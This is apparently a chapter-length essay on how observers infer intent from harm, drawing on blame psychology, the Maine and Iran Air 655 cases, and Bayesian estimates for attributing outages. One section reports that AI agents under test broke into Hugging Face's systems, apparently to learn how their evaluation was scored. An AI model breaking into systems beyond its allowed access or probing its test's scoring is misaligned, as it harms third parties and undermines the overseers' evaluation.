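These findings would make more sense if people assumed from the start that acts are deliberate and needed a reason to think otherwise. Rosset (2008) argues in *It's no accident* that people judge human behaviour this way. In one study, participants read sentences such as "He set the house on fire" and decided whether each described an accident or a deliberate act. Those who had to answer quickly judged more of the acts to be intentional. In another study, participants described actions in their own words, and tended to describe even typical accidents, such as breaking a vase, as intentional. Rosset proposes that people first see an act as intentional, and that time pressure prevents them from making the effort to correct this.

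Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012), in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*, tested the effect of time pressure again and found that participants were no more likely to call ambiguous actions intentional when they had to hurry. Participants also responded faster and more consistently to unintentional actions than to intentional ones, the opposite of what one would expect if calling an action unintentional required an effortful correction of an initial judgment that it was intentional.

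The grammar of the sentences may explain part of the effect. Strickland, Fisher and colleagues (2014), in *Syntax and intentionality*, asked about the intentions of both the subject and the object of a sentence. Under time pressure, participants were more likely to say that the subject had acted intentionally but less likely to say so of the object. If that is right, the default assumption that an act was intentional depends as much on position in the sentence as on people's view of human behaviour. This also matters for incident reports, because "The agent brought down the booking system" makes the agent the subject and may suggest a purpose that "The booking system went down after a command from the agent" does not.

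Rosset's studies examined how people interpret an act, using time pressure, spontaneous descriptions and memory. Burning down a house is worse than breaking a vase, but the studies did not compare worse and milder results of the same act. A default towards intention would affect judgments of a one-minute outage and a day-long outage alike. Severity would matter only if it strengthened the default or made observers less willing to correct it, and neither Rosset nor the critics tested that.

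People also differ in how readily they see intention. *Intention Seekers* (Brotherton and French, 2015) reports two studies in which people who interpreted ambiguous events as intentional were also more likely to believe conspiracy theories. A related trait, hostile attribution bias, is the tendency to interpret ambiguous situations as intentionally hostile. A driver with this bias takes being cut off in traffic as an insult and may start tailgating. The bias predicts aggression and conflict and is more common among people with schizophrenia or traumatic brain injury, according to *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (Lyu, Combs and colleagues, 2025).

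The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire is one of the most widely used measures of hostile attribution bias. Participants imagine themselves in fifteen unpleasant situations, of which five are clearly deliberate, five are accidental and five are ambiguous, as when a group of teenagers laughs while the participant walks past. They explain in their own words why the other person acted that way and what they would do about it. They also rate how intentional the act was, how angry they feel and how much they blame the person.

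The questionnaire varies how clear the other person's intention is, but it never presents the same act with both a milder and a worse ending. A person's score therefore can't show whether severity makes them more suspicious. A researcher could test this by writing both endings for each ambiguous situation.

### The *Maine*

The battleship USS *Maine* exploded and sank in Havana harbour on the evening of 15 February 1898, with the loss of about 260 of its crew. Cuba was then a Spanish colony in revolt, and many Americans sympathised with the rebels. Within two days William Randolph Hearst's *New York Journal* announced that the explosion was the work of an enemy. Spanish investigators thought something had exploded inside the ship, but a US Navy court of inquiry under Captain William Sampson reported in March that a mine under the hull had set off the forward magazines. The court could not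 say who was responsible. Congress cited the destruction of the ship in its April resolution demanding that Spain leave Cuba, and the two countries were at war within days.

Later inquiries did not settle the cause. In 1911 the US Army Corps of Engineers drained the water from around the wreck, and a second Navy board also concluded that the first explosion had come from outside the hull, but at a different point. Admiral Hyman Rickover's 1976 study, *How the Battleship Maine Was Destroyed*, found no sign of a mine and suggested that a fire in a coal bunker had heated the magazine next to it. An analysis commissioned by *National Geographic* for the centenary in 1998 concluded that either explanation was possible.

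The investigators agreed that the ship's own ammunition did most of the damage, so the scale of the disaster does little to show which explanation is right. Either a small mine or a smouldering bunker could have ignited the powder. The death toll was high largely because most of the sailors had their quarters in the forward part of the ship, near the magazines, and that was true whatever started the explosion.

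Americans may have blamed Spain for the explosion aboard the *Maine* partly because so many men died, but the deaths were not the only possible reason. Other American warships had bunker fires in the 1890s that did far less damage, and nobody treated them as attacks. Unlike those ships, the *Maine* was moored in the harbour of a colony in revolt, in the middle of a newspaper campaign for intervention. Any of these circumstances could have led the public to suspect Spain. To measure the effect of the deaths, one would need to know how Americans would have reacted to a small explosion aboard the *Maine* on the same night in the same harbour.

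### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down an Iranian airliner on a scheduled flight to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The American government said the crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. The Iranian government called the attack deliberate.

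Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American military inquiry, which supported the crew's account of what they had believed. The ship's own recordings showed that the airliner had been climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The inquiry attributed this error to stress and to the crew unconsciously distorting the data to fit the attack they expected. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, also attributed the shooting to errors in identifying the aircraft. In 1992 Admiral William Crowe, who had been the most senior American military officer when the airliner was shot down, acknowledged that the *Vincennes* had been inside Iranian waters. This strengthens the argument that its captain was reckless, but it is not evidence that he knew he was firing at an airliner. In 1996 the United States agreed to compensate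 the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

The crew fired on purpose and meant to destroy the aircraft, but both inquiries found that they did not mean to kill civilians. An observer who answers "yes, it was intentional" may be referring to the attack on the aircraft or to the killing, as with the man who shoots at his neighbour's house. The number of deaths does not help to decide whether the crew meant to kill civilians. If the same Airbus had been carrying three crew members and no passengers, the radar data, the warnings, the time available to the captain and the evidence about what he believed would have been the same.

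Factors other than severity also affect such judgments, as a comparison with another airliner shows. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 after it strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. In *Framing U.S. Coverage of International News* (1991), the political scientist Robert Entman found that American news organisations presented the Korean case as a moral outrage and the Iranian one as a technical failure. The death tolls were similar, so severity can't explain the difference. Loyalty to one's own side probably explains much of it, but the facts differed too. The Soviet pilot had followed his target for some time and seen its lights, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* had only a few minutes to decide and could see the aircraft only on radar.

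### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was clearly not an accident like a disk failure, because hundreds of agents took part and coordinated their actions, but their aim is harder to establish. In an independent investigation published in August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the test's scoring worked. On that reading, the break-in was deliberate but harming Hugging Face was not its purpose. An observer who inferred hostility from the damage would then have been wrong about the agents' aim. METR could examine the agents' messages and reasoning, which the victim of an attack does not normally have.

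## The culpable control theory and its rivals

Most observers have limited evidence of what someone intended, and psychologists disagree about how they judge intent from it. In Mark Alicke's culpable control theory, people react to the harm first and then interpret the evidence of intent to suit their reaction. Bertram Malle and his colleagues think that people judge intent first and blame afterwards. Joshua Knobe thinks that moral judgment is part of what people mean by "intentionally", so they make no mistake when it affects their answers. These views differ on how judgments of intent should change when only the outcome gets worse.

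### Three links and a reaction

In older theories of blame, the observer proceeds like a court, establishing cause, then foresight and intent, then any excuse, before assigning blame. In *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, Alicke (2000) objected that these theories describe how a rational person ought to assign blame but don't explain why people so often fail to do it that way. His model keeps the same considerations and adds the feelings that distort people's judgments of them.

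Alicke treats cause, foresight and intent as aspects of one thing, the actor's control over what happened. He divides a harmful event into the actor's mind, the actor's behaviour and the consequences, and asks how strongly each is linked to the others:

- The link from mind to behaviour is strong when the actor acts on purpose and understands what he is doing. It is weaker when someone threatens him, and an epileptic seizure breaks it almost completely.
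- The link from behaviour to consequence is strong when the act was enough to cause the harm. It is weaker when other causes contributed, or when the harm would have happened anyway.
- The link from mind to consequence is strong when the actor wanted the harm and foresaw how it would come about. Observers may also count harm that he should have foreseen.

Each link can be stronger or weaker. The severity effect concerns the link from mind to consequence, because the question is whether the actor meant the harm rather than the act.

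People assess these links more or less deliberately. At the same time they have what Alicke calls spontaneous evaluations, which are quick and only partly conscious reactions to the actor, the act and the outcome. Some concern relevant facts, such as a cruel motive, while others concern the actor's looks, race or reputation. An unfavourable reaction makes people want to blame whoever provoked it most.

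That wish can raise blame directly, without changing the observer's view of the facts. It can also lead to blame validation, in which the observer handles the evidence so that it supports the blame. She may accept weaker evidence than she normally would, see the same evidence as more incriminating, or look for more evidence on one side only. Alicke thinks people also prefer explanations that involve a person, even when they feel no hostility, partly because it is easier to imagine a person acting differently than to imagine a storm doing so. He mentions the crash of TWA Flight 800 in 1996, which soon led to unfounded rumours of a military conspiracy.

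### The outage under the model

Suppose the agent sent the faulty command to correct an order, without having read the supplier's published warning. An observer with no strong feelings would find the link from mind to behaviour strong, since the agent sent the command on purpose. The link from behaviour to consequence is weaker, because the command stopped the main server, but the outage would not have lasted a day if the standby server had been working. The link from mind to consequence is very weak, since the agent neither wanted nor foresaw an outage, so the act would look like negligence at most.

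Now suppose the observer is the supplier's operations manager, who has just lost two large customers. She may treat one unread warning as enough to show recklessness, although she would want more proof after a one-minute outage. She may play down the dead standby server and take a log entry marking the order as urgent as a sign that the agent cared about nothing else. She may search the records for earlier complaints about the agent but not for the supplier's own maintenance failures. After a one-minute outage, she would have had the same warning and log but less desire to use them against anybody.

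It is less certain that she would call the outage an attack. Alicke points out that people are less willing to infer intent when the consequence is out of proportion to the actor's goal. If someone jumps out from behind a bush to startle a friend, and the friend dies of a heart attack, few observers will think he meant to kill. A day-long outage is similarly out of proportion to the goal of correcting an order. The outage would look more deliberate if the firm running the agent competed with the supplier.

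Alicke and Rose add in *Culpable Control and Causal Deviance* that reactions influence judgment most when the evidence is ambiguous and very little when it is clear. The model therefore predicts the most distortion when evidence such as logs is missing.

In his 2000 article, Alicke uses severity to explain judgments of negligence. Walster's participants knew that the young man might not have set his handbrake properly. Alicke suggests that they disliked the serious consequences, so they thought him more careless about the brake and then blamed him more. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde later applied the culpable control model to judgments of intent, after they saw the French judges' ratings of the mayor.

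### Drivers, homeowners and psychiatrists

In an experiment Alicke published in 1992, a driver has an accident while speeding home to hide either an anniversary present or a vial of cocaine from his parents. The road is slippery and something obscures a stop sign. Participants judged whether his speeding or these conditions did more to cause the accident, and put more weight on the speeding when he was hiding cocaine.

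Alicke concludes that dislike of the motive led participants to exaggerate the driver's causal role. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, reply that participants may have assumed that a man hiding cocaine would drive faster and pay less attention than a man hiding a present. Nobody asked the participants about this, so the experiment can't rule it out. It also varied only the motive, not the severity of the accident.

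Other experiments varied the outcome of the story. A 1994 study by Alicke, Teresa Davis and Mark Pezzo used much the same story as the one about Peter Garmess, with either a dangerous criminal or the daughter's boyfriend as the victim. Participants rated how much various facts, such as the homeowner's bad mood and the two beers he had drunk, had contributed to the shooting. They thought these facts had contributed more when the victim was the boyfriend. The causal ratings did not account for the extra blame the homeowner received in that version, so Alicke concludes that participants blamed him first and then adjusted their ratings to match.

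Another 1994 experiment concerned a psychiatrist deciding whether to release a patient. Participants learned his decision and its outcome, then judged whether each of several facts supported the decision. One fact was that a court had sent the patient to hospital after he assaulted a man in a bar. When the decision ended badly, participants thought the facts better supported the option he had rejected. This fits blame validation, but hindsight could produce the same result without any wish to blame, because an observer who knows that the patient later attacked a woman will find the earlier assault more significant.

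A study of negligent homicide gives better evidence about which judgment comes first. Participants who assessed the defendant's legal responsibility before evaluating the facts thought the facts pointed more strongly to guilt than participants who evaluated the facts first. Because the researchers controlled the order of the questions, they did not have to infer the order of the judgments from correlations. But participants may only have wanted to be consistent with an answer they had already given.

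To test for a biased search for evidence, Mazzocco and Alicke told participants about a subway passenger who felt threatened by four teenagers asking for money and shot one of them dead. Some participants learned that the teenagers were gang members, and others that they were star athletes collecting for their football team. Participants could then read the testimony of any three of four witnesses. Two of the four favoured the prosecution and two the defence. Among those told about athletes, 75% chose more prosecution than defence testimony, compared with 40% of those told about gang members. This is the most direct evidence for the search Alicke describes, but when he reported it in 2000, it came from a manuscript still in preparation.

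In 2004 Mazzocco, Alicke and Davis argued that outcome bias is robust and affects blame whether or not the actor was already at fault. Nobes and colleagues' later experiment suggests otherwise, since the boyfriend's death made no significant difference when Garmess was unarmed. Malle and colleagues also point out that some experiments in this line of work, including those from 2004, had a control group that did not learn who the victim was. This group typically blamed the actor about as much as participants who read about the worse outcome, and only the milder outcome changed blame, by lowering it. This suggests that people excuse an actor when the victim was a criminal, rather than look for reasons to condemn him when the victim was innocent. The objection is not conclusive, because a control group that reads about a fatal shooting has already read about a serious harm.

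### Intent in unclear cases

Most of this work concerned causation in cases where the actors' intentions were clear. Rogers, Alicke and colleagues (2019), in *Causal deviance and the ascription of intent and blame*, studied cases in which the actor obviously caused the outcome but observers had to guess the intention.

In their first study, Melissa is at home with her daughter when she hears a man in the kitchen. She fires at a window to scare him off, but the bullet ricochets off a beam and misses his head by less than an inch. The man is her neighbour Arnold, who has walked in through an open door. In one version, Melissa and her husband are quarrelsome and almost everyone dislikes them, and Arnold has come to deliver a package. In the other, Arnold is quarrelsome and has come to complain about the grass. The 93 students each read one version and answered questions on 11-point scales.

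| Judgment of Melissa | Melissa is dislikable | Arnold is dislikable |
|---|---|---|
| To blame | 6.81 | 5.00 |
| Should have foreseen it | 6.98 | 5.60 |
| Intended to injure Arnold | 4.69 | 3.20 |
| Came close to killing him | 9.53 | 8.00 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Participants even thought the bullet had come closer to killing Arnold when they disliked Melissa, although it missed by the same distance either way. Both averages for intent were below the middle of the scale, so the typical participant did not think she meant to injure him, but dislike made participants less sure of this.

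Rogers and colleagues then tested whether the data fit the order that Alicke's model requires, in which dislike raises blame, blame raises perceived foresight, and foresight raises perceived intent. The data did fit, but only just, as the estimated effect along this path was 0.106, with a confidence interval from 0.005 to 0.366. As in the flood experiments, participants gave all the ratings in one sitting, so the statistics can't show that blame came first. Participants may have reasoned in the opposite direction, from intent to blame, because a woman who often starts quarrels is more likely than a friendly one to want to hurt a neighbour. The researchers report that two further studies, one varying the actor's character and the other the actor's attitude to the outcome, also supported their model.

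An experiment in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, by Alicke, Rogers and Taylor, involves a harm that is closer to an accident. A journalist named Joan secretly puts a sedative in a friend's drink before a job interview. In one version she wants to help her friend, because the interviewer likes calm people, and in the other she wants to ruin her friend's chances, because the interviewer likes energetic people. In both versions, the friend has an allergic reaction that Joan could not have predicted and becomes very ill. Participants thought Joan intended the illness more when she had wanted to ruin the interview. But the malicious Joan did want to harm her friend in some way, and participants who rated her higher for intent may have been thinking of that harm.

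Alicke and colleagues acknowledge that they have found no consistent pattern in how observers reach their judgments. Judgments of cause or intent sometimes account for the effect on blame and sometimes seem to be justifications that people add afterwards. They also see some sense in suspecting people, because wrongly assuming harmful intent is usually safer than wrongly assuming goodwill, although it can lead to false accusations and unjustified retaliation. That could be a good reason to take precautions after a serious outage, but it does not make it more likely that somebody caused the outage on purpose.

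### Intent first, blame afterwards

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, sorted theories of blame into "blame-early" models, in which blame comes before judgments about the actor's mind, and "blame-late" models, in which it comes after. Their own path model is blame-late. It has the same steps that Malle described in his later review, and its distinctive claim is that the judgment of intent splits them into two paths, one about the actor's reasons and one about prevention. Observers may go through the steps in an instant, and can skip any step that the event has already settled, such as whether a school shooting was deliberate.

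Steve Guglielmo and Malle tested the order of the steps by telling participants about bad events and letting them ask for more information. Participants mostly asked first about who or what had caused the event, then whether it was intentional, and then, for intentional acts, about reasons. When the researchers instead offered specific pieces of information, participants' preferences followed the same order, even when they had only two seconds to decide. These results are good evidence about how people investigate a case but weaker evidence against Alicke's theory, because an observer who already wants to blame someone could ask the same questions in the same order.

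In another set of experiments, Andrew Monroe and Malle gave participants a short report, such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to describe an accident. Participants judged blame, received new information and could then revise their judgment. They were slower to revise it when the information gave Eric's reasons, which meant that the act was intentional, than when it concerned whether he could have prevented the injury. One would expect this delay if people have to go back and reconsider intent.

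Monroe and Malle also used this method to look for a wish to blame. Someone who wants to blame Eric should accept information that makes him look worse more readily than information that makes him look better. In four studies, participants adjusted their judgments about equally in both directions, and their final judgments were on average the same as those of a control group that had received all the information at once. This result is evidence against a general wish to blame, but Alicke expects such a wish to have little influence when the evidence is clear, and the new information in these studies was explicit. The studies also did not test whether a worse injury would have made participants less willing to revise their judgments.

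Malle and colleagues explain most of the findings about bad characters and bad outcomes as reasonable inference. A vignette leaves out much of what people would normally know, so readers search the details it gives for clues about the actor's mind. Malle and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Janice Nadler, in which an actor's character affected blame when each participant read about one actor but not when participants compared two. Nadler thinks character influences blame unconsciously, so people correct for it once they notice it. Malle and colleagues think the comparison lets people see that character made no difference to what happened. Either explanation could also apply to judgments of the mothers in Kneer and Machery's bathtub story.

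In the path model, severity can affect judgments in two ways. It raises blame directly, because killing a pedestrian violates a more serious norm than bumping into one. It can also be evidence of the actor's state of mind, since terrible outcomes usually come from greater carelessness or a more determined plan. Malle and colleagues cite a 1982 study by Frank Fincham in which worse damage led participants to infer a stronger desire to cause it, and the inferred desire predicted blame. But if observers know that the additional harm was due to chance, it is not evidence about the actor's mind, and under the path model they have no reason to change their judgment of intent.

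### Morality in the meaning of the word

Alicke and Knobe both think that moral judgment affects judgments of intent, but only Alicke considers this a distortion. He thinks people react badly to the chairman because he doesn't care about harming the environment, and so exaggerate his intent. Knobe thinks they apply the ordinary concept of intentional action correctly, and that the concept takes into account whether the result was good or bad. In 2009 Dean Pettit and Knobe compared "intentionally" with words like "cold". People call beer at room temperature warm and coffee at the same temperature cold, because they expect beer to be cooler. Similarly, they expect a decent chairman to oppose harm and favour benefits. An indifferent chairman favours a benefit less than they expect, so they don't say he helped intentionally, but he also opposes harm less than they expect, so they say he harmed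 intentionally.

Most of the French judges kept their different answers after reading both versions. This fits Knobe's view, but a legal rule that foreseen harm counts as intended would also explain it.

Guglielmo and Malle have evidence that the yes-or-no question encourages the effect. Most people say yes when asked whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. But when Guglielmo and Malle let participants choose the most accurate description of what he did, only 1% chose "intentionally" and 86% chose "knowingly". Malle and colleagues take this to mean that participants hear the yes-or-no question as an invitation to say whether he was at fault. If moral evaluation were part of the concept of intentional action, we would expect more than 1% to choose "intentionally" even with "knowingly" available, though someone who thinks both words are true may choose the more specific one.

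### Broken norms as evidence

In *Norms inform mental state ascriptions* (2010), the psychologists Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo argue that the Knobe effect is a rational inference. People may follow a norm only because it is the norm, so their behaviour reveals little about what they want. Someone who breaks a norm must have had a reason strong enough to outweigh it, so his behaviour is better evidence about his mind. The norm need not be moral, so the account fits the story of the chief executive in Nazi Germany, who broke a norm that few participants would have defended.

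Uttich and Lombrozo's account has difficulty with the chairman's case because he has already told the vice-president that he knows what will happen and doesn't care, which leaves participants little to infer. The account works best when the actor's state of mind is uncertain. In those cases, it explains why breaking a rule looks more deliberate than following one. For example, an agent that sent its command against the supplier's terms of use would look more deliberate than one that followed them, however long the outage lasted.

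### Predictions for a worse outcome

Of the four accounts, only Alicke's includes an explicit claim that people distort evidence after bad outcomes. The other predictions in the table are inferences from the theories' general claims about intent. In the first two columns of predictions, everything the actor did and knew is the same, and the harm is worse only by chance. The last column covers cases like the beach town, in which the actor knew beforehand how bad the harm would be.

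| Account | Worse by chance, actor's mind clear | Worse by chance, actor's mind unclear | Actor knew it would be worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpable control | Intent rises slightly, if at all | Intent rises, unless the harm is out of proportion to the actor's goal | Intent rises |
| Path model | No change | No change, unless observers take the damage as a clue to intent | Intent may rise, because accepting worse harm is a clue to desire |
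| Knobe | No change | No definite prediction | Intent rises if badness counts by degrees |
| Norm violation | No change | No change | Intent rises if worse harm breaks a stronger norm |

All four accounts can explain the largest known severity effect, from the beach town, so it doesn't help to choose between them. The later studies that found no rise in judgments of intentionality when both harms were serious are harder for Alicke's account to explain than for the others, since observers presumably react more strongly to worse injuries. Those studies also suggest that, if Knobe is right, the judgment depends on whether a result is bad, not on how bad it is.

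When the evidence about an actor's mental state is clear, most results agree with the prediction that the severity of the harm will not change judgments of that state. The child's death in the bathtub did not affect ratings of what the mother knew, and the size of the suppliers' losses rarely affected judgments of Devin's intent. Alicke's model allows for such results, but this makes it harder to test, because researchers can count an effect as support and explain the absence of one by saying the evidence may have been too clear. To avoid this, they would have to measure how ambiguous a case is before they vary its outcome.

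The accounts differ most when the additional harm is due to chance and the actor's mind is unclear, as in the supplier's case. Hardly any studies have tested such cases. The closest result comes from LeBoeuf and Norton's story of the crashed computer. On the path model, the loss of the student's job should not have made participants suspect the virus more, because it was not evidence about the crash. But it did, which favours Alicke, unless participants were only looking for a cause as large as its effect.

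### When intent makes the harm look worse

All these accounts take the amount of harm as given and explain how observers judge the actor. In 2013 the psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske reported an effect in the opposite direction. Their participants judged a harm to be worse when someone caused it intentionally than when an identical harm was accidental. The effect appeared in monetary estimates as well as ratings, and it persisted when participants had an incentive to be accurate. Ames and Fiske attribute it to a motive to blame, which people satisfy by exaggerating the harm.

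Malle and colleagues doubt that explanation. Ames and Fiske measured the motive mainly by asking how much blame the actor deserved, which is a judgment, not a motive. A wish to blame that could be satisfied should fade once the culprit has been caught, but in one experiment participants still rated the intentional harm as worse. Malle and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied on experience, since intentional acts probably do more damage in general. This explanation is more convincing when the harm is described vaguely than when the damage has a definite price.

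Whichever explanation is right, the finding matters for anyone who uses real cases to study the severity effect. If damage figures are higher in reports of attacks than in reports of accidents, the attacks may have done more damage, or the damage may have made people suspect an attack. Or the reports' writers may have already suspected an attack and estimated more damage for that reason. Experiments avoid this problem by telling participants how bad the harm was.

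The two effects could also reinforce each other. Suppose that a one standard deviation increase in perceived harm raises perceived intent by *b* standard deviations, and a one standard deviation increase in perceived intent raises perceived harm by *c*. Any initial increase in suspicion then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *bc*). If *b* and *c* are both 0.3, which would be generous given the weak evidence for the severity effect, the increase is only about 10% larger. If both are 0.5, it is a third larger. For example, a supplier that suspects sabotage might add the two lost customers to the cost of the outage without asking whether they were leaving anyway, and then find the larger total a little more suspicious.

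## When severity is evidence of intent

An observer can suspect an attack more strongly after a day-long outage than after a one-minute outage without being biased. Many attackers try to do as much damage as they can, while most accidents are trivial. If that holds for a supplier's outages, a long one is some evidence of an attack, and the supplier would be wrong to ignore it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often attacks do severe damage compared with accidents.

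### Bayes' rule and a severe outage

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, which here means the probability that an outage was an attack divided by the probability that it was an accident:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds before the evidence come from the base rate, the share of outages that are attacks. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the outage was an attack, divided by its probability if the outage was an accident.

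Suppose that attacks cause 5% of the supplier's outages, and that attacks and accidents differ in severity as follows.

| Outage | Share of accidents | Share of attacks | Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 3% |
| Moderate | 9% | 30% | 3.3 | 15% |
| Severe | 1% | 20% | 20 | 51% |

At a base rate of 5%, the odds that an outage was an attack are 1 to 19. A severe outage is 20 times as likely after an attack as after an accident, so it raises the odds to 20 to 19, a probability of about 51%. A minor outage lowers the probability from 5% to 3%, because accidents are minor more often than attacks are.

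Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 outages, 50 are attacks and 950 are accidents. On average, 10 of the attacks and 9.5 of the accidents are severe. About half of severe outages are therefore attacks, even though only one attack in five is severe.

It is a fallacy, called affirming the consequent, to reason that attacks do severe damage, this outage did severe damage, and so it was an attack. The argument leaves out how often accidents do severe damage. If 20% of accidents were severe, the same rate as for attacks, the supplier would learn nothing from the severity. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, accused John Hershey and Jonathan Baron of a probabilistic version of this fallacy in their 1992 argument that researchers had not established that judging by outcomes is a bias. Bayes' rule resolves part of this dispute, because an outcome is relevant if and only if its likelihood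 ratio differs from 1. This is also why Hedden can defend some hindsight as reasonable.

### Base rates in real outages

A base rate of 5% is realistic for some systems. European telecom operators must report major incidents, and *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) summarises the reports for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Malicious actions caused 6% of the 1,930 incidents reported between 2012 and 2024, and 8% of the 188 reported in 2024.

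The severity figures match the example less closely. The table gives the average loss per incident in millions of user hours (users affected multiplied by the hours the incident lasted), calculated from the totals for each cause.

| Cause | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 36 | 5 |
| Human errors | 6 | 11 |
| Natural phenomena | 6 | 24 |
| Malicious actions | 13 | 12 |

Malicious actions did not cause the largest average loss in either year. On average, they caused about half as much loss as other incidents in 2023 and about 1.4 times as much in 2024. A few huge incidents can dominate such averages. In 2023, faulty software changes accounted for 2,731 million of the 3,906 million hours lost. The averages therefore can't supply a likelihood ratio, which depends on how often each cause produces an outage of a given size, but nothing in them suggests a ratio near 20.

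The "malicious" category also includes harm that nobody intended. Telecom users lost 30 million hours to cable theft in 2024, but a thief presumably wants the cable. If he knows the network will fail, he harms its users knowingly rather than intentionally.

Operators report only major incidents, so the 6% figure is not the base rate for outages in general. Suppose that the severity pattern in the example held for telecoms and that operators reported every moderate or severe outage but no minor ones. They would report half of attacks but only a tenth of accidents, so attacks would be five times as likely to enter the statistics. If attacks made up 6% of reported incidents, they would then make up about 1.3% of all outages. Learning that an outage was severe would raise the probability of attack from 1.3% to about 20%. An observer who started from 6% would arrive at 56%, because they would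 count some of the evidence from severity twice.

Base rates can also change quickly. CERT.at (2026), Austria's computer emergency response team, reports that malicious actions suddenly overtook malfunctions in EU-wide incident figures in 2025, after system failures had long dominated. ENISA presented the figures without explaining the change. If an observer took a base rate of 50% from such data, the likelihood ratio of 20 would make the probability of an attack 95% after a severe outage. With a base rate of 1%, the probability would be 17%. Two observers can therefore agree on how strongly severity indicates an attack and still disagree about whether a particular outage was one.

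### Severity that depends on the victim

Suppose again that the faulty command causes a day-long outage only if the supplier's standby server fails to start, which has a 2% chance of happening. If the sender has no influence over the standby, a day-long outage has a 2% chance whether the command was an attack or a mistake. The likelihood ratio is 2%/2%, or 1, so the probability of attack stays at 5%.

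The patient's death was just as uninformative in the bypass case from Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). A supplier with no standby server would also learn nothing about intent from the length of an outage, because every outage would be long, whether or not someone caused it deliberately.

But a careful attacker might disable the standby beforehand or wait until it is out of action. Suppose one attacker in ten does this. The probability of a day-long outage after an attack is then 10% plus 2% of the remaining 90%, or 11.8%. The likelihood ratio is 5.9, so a day-long outage raises the probability of an attack from 5% to about 24%. If an engineer then finds that a worn disk had stopped the standby and that nobody outside the supplier could have known, the probability falls back to 5%. The most useful thing to investigate is therefore why the outage lasted so long,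 since the cause determines whether its length is evidence of an attack.

### Attackers who keep the damage small

The example assumes that half of all attacks are at least moderate in severity. Some attackers, however, try to do little harm. According to CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, espionage and prepositioning (gaining access to a system to use later) accounted for 38% of the malicious activity recorded against EU institutions and the organisations around them. A spy who crashes a booking system has probably done so by mistake, since the crash may expose him.

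Suppose that 38% of the attacks in the example are of this kind and never cause more than a minor outage, while the rest follow the original pattern. Only 12.4% of attacks then cause severe outages, and the probability of attack after a severe outage falls from 51% to 39%. After a minor outage, it rises from 2.8% to 3.9%. The number of hidden attacks changes more, with 34 or 35 of the 50 attacks now causing only minor outages, up from 25. A supplier that investigates only its worst outages would miss most of the attacks on it and might conclude that attackers always do severe damage.

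Other attackers do want to cause damage. Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger report in *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* that over 69% of the operations attributed to actors of Russian origin included disruptive elements, up from 55% previously. They also describe a severe attack on Poland's energy grid that defenders stopped before it had a measurable effect. Judged only by its damage, that attack would look minor. Severity is weaker evidence of intent when good defences limit the damage from attacks or poor defences make accidents worse. The likelihood ratio therefore depends on which attackers the victim faces and how well it can resist them.

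### Counting the same damage twice

An observer who correctly puts the probability of attack at 51% after a severe outage may then mistakenly count the severity a second time. This multiplies the odds of 20 to 19 by 20 again and raises the probability to about 95%. For a moderate outage, the same mistake would raise the probability from 15% to 37%.

It is easy to count severity twice without noticing. An investigator may read that about half of severe outages are attacks, a figure that already takes severity into account, and then argue that this outage is especially suspicious because it was severe. Two colleagues may each become suspicious because of the damage and then treat the other's suspicion as independent support. Or the damage may make a neutral log entry look sinister, as in Alicke's account of blame validation, and the observer may count the entry as separate evidence. In each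 case, the observer can check by asking how probable the additional evidence would be after an equally damaging accident. If the log entry is as likely after such an accident as after an equally damaging attack, it adds no evidence of intent.

### Whether people think worse outcomes are likelier

To apply Bayes' rule, an observer needs to estimate how often accidents are severe. People may do this badly, because how much they dislike an outcome can affect how probable they think it is. German-speaking participants who read versions of the chairman story judged a bad side effect more probable than a good one, even when the objective probabilities didn't justify this. Like Knobe's original experiment, the study compared bad effects with good ones, so it doesn't show that people think very bad effects are more likely than mildly bad ones.

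If observers overestimated how often accidents are severe, they would be less likely to suspect an attack. Suppose an observer believes that 5% of accidents are severe, when the true figure is 1%. The likelihood ratio for a severe outage drops from 20 to 4, and the probability of attack after a severe outage is 17% instead of 51%. But an observer who thinks that faulty commands often cause disasters may well judge the sender more harshly in another way, as someone who must have known, or should have known, how dangerous the command was.

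Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, varied how bad an event was. Participants saw an unambiguous representation of the event's objective probability, yet still judged a controllable event more likely when it was extremely bad than when it was closer to neutral. Harris and colleagues suggest that participants allowed for one error being worse than the other, and don't conclude that dislike distorts people's sense of probability. If underestimating a danger is worse than overestimating it, it makes sense to give a high estimate, as a weather forecaster might when people have to decide whether to leave a flood plain. An operations manager who says "I'm 70% sure this was an attack" may therefore be expressing both a belief and a view about which mistake would be worse.

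### Belief and retaliation

Deciding what to do about an outage requires more than a probability. Suppose the supplier can retaliate against the firm that runs the agent, for example by suing it or ending all dealings with it. Let *F* be the cost of retaliating when the outage was an accident, *M* the cost of letting an attack pass, and *p* the probability of attack. Retaliating has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Retaliation is cheaper when

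*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

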